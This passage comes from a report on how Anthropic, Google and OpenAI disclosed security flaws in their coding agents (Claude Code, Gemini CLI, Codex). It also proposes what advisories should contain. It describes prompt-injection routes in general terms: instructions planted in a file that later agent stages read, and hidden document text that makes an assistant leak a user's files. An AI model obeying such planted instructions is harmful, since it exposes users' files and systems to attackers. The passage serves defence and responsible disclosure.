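The researchers, from the security company Novee, reported it through HackerOne. Wiz writes that Anthropic fixed it promptly and published an advisory on 13 June, ten days before the CVE record. But Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, writes that Anthropic issued several patches while the researchers were still reporting problems and assigned an ID only at the end. He also reports that the researchers had run commands on Anthropic's systems and stolen keys. The CVE record covers only the leak through Hugging Face, so readers can't tell from it which patch fixed the other problems.

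Waiting for the last patch before publishing an advisory can be sensible if an earlier one would point attackers to an unpatched vulnerability. But once everything is patched, the advisory should list each patch and what it changed, so that people who installed only the first one know they need the others.

The second flaw, in Gemini CLI, was an ordinary coding error. According to the CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), Gemini CLI didn't safely handle text from a settings file, so an attacker could run commands before the sandbox started. Google assigned the CVE ID itself and credited two reporters, one of them from Novee. GitLab's *Gemini CLI* (2026) dates the advisory to 24 April, but the CVE record didn't appear until June. Teams whose tools read GitHub's advisories could therefore have learned of the flaw two months before teams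 that track only CVE IDs.

Anthropic gave the flaw without an ID a higher severity score than the one with an ID, so severity doesn't explain which flaws got IDs. More likely, the later flaws looked more like conventional bugs, each with a faulty list or piece of code and a version that fixed it. But Anthropic had also changed the code in response to Guan's report, so it could have named the versions without that change. It would have had to add to the record that the change blocked only part of the attack.

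The two IDs show that Anthropic and Google were willing to publish records about their agents within a few months of the criticism. The flaws were different, so the IDs don't show that the criticism caused this. GitHub, not Anthropic, assigned the ID for Claude Code. In April, Lindsey Cerkovnik, then head of CISA's vulnerability coordination work, told a conference that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine. SecurityWeek has since listed her as Anthropic's new head of vulnerability disclosure.

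### Publishing when part of the risk remains

Calling a flaw "fixed" can mislead people when the model may still follow an attacker's instructions. An advisory should separate the attacks that ordinary code now prevents from those the developer has only made less likely. For the latter, it should give the attack success rate before and after the change and explain how the developer measured it.

It should also tell users how to protect themselves from the remaining risk. Anthropic's advice to require approval for outsiders' pull requests was useful, but an advisory would have reached more of the people who needed it. OpenAI faced a similar problem when Novee found that attackers could leave instructions for its Codex agent in a file that later stages of an automated task would read. Underhill reports that OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as untrusted.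 Other organisations with the same arrangement had to make the change themselves and may still be exposed.

Google's advisory for Gemini CLI, as reproduced in Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, is a good model for describing a fix. It explains that earlier versions automatically trusted the settings in a project's folder when no person was present, and warns that the fix could interrupt some existing automated tasks. Administrators who know about an interruption in advance can plan for it, and are less likely to undo the fix when something stops working.

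The company behind Marta's assistant could publish something like this:

> Hidden text in a document could make Example Assistant leak your files ...

The draft leaves out the planted paragraph because customers don't need it to protect themselves and an attacker could try it on another product. The draft does name the route, so that other developers can check whether their own chat windows load outside images. If the company had found a real theft, it would replace the sentence about the search with what it knew about the attacker's server, so that customers could look for the server's address in their own network logs.

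The company should publish the advisory on a page that people can read without logging in, as the CVE rules require of suppliers that are CNAs. It should also email the advisory to the administrators of every firm that had connected a shared drive, because few of them will check that page. If someone later finds an older conversation in which a real file leaked, the company should contact the affected customer and then correct the advisory.
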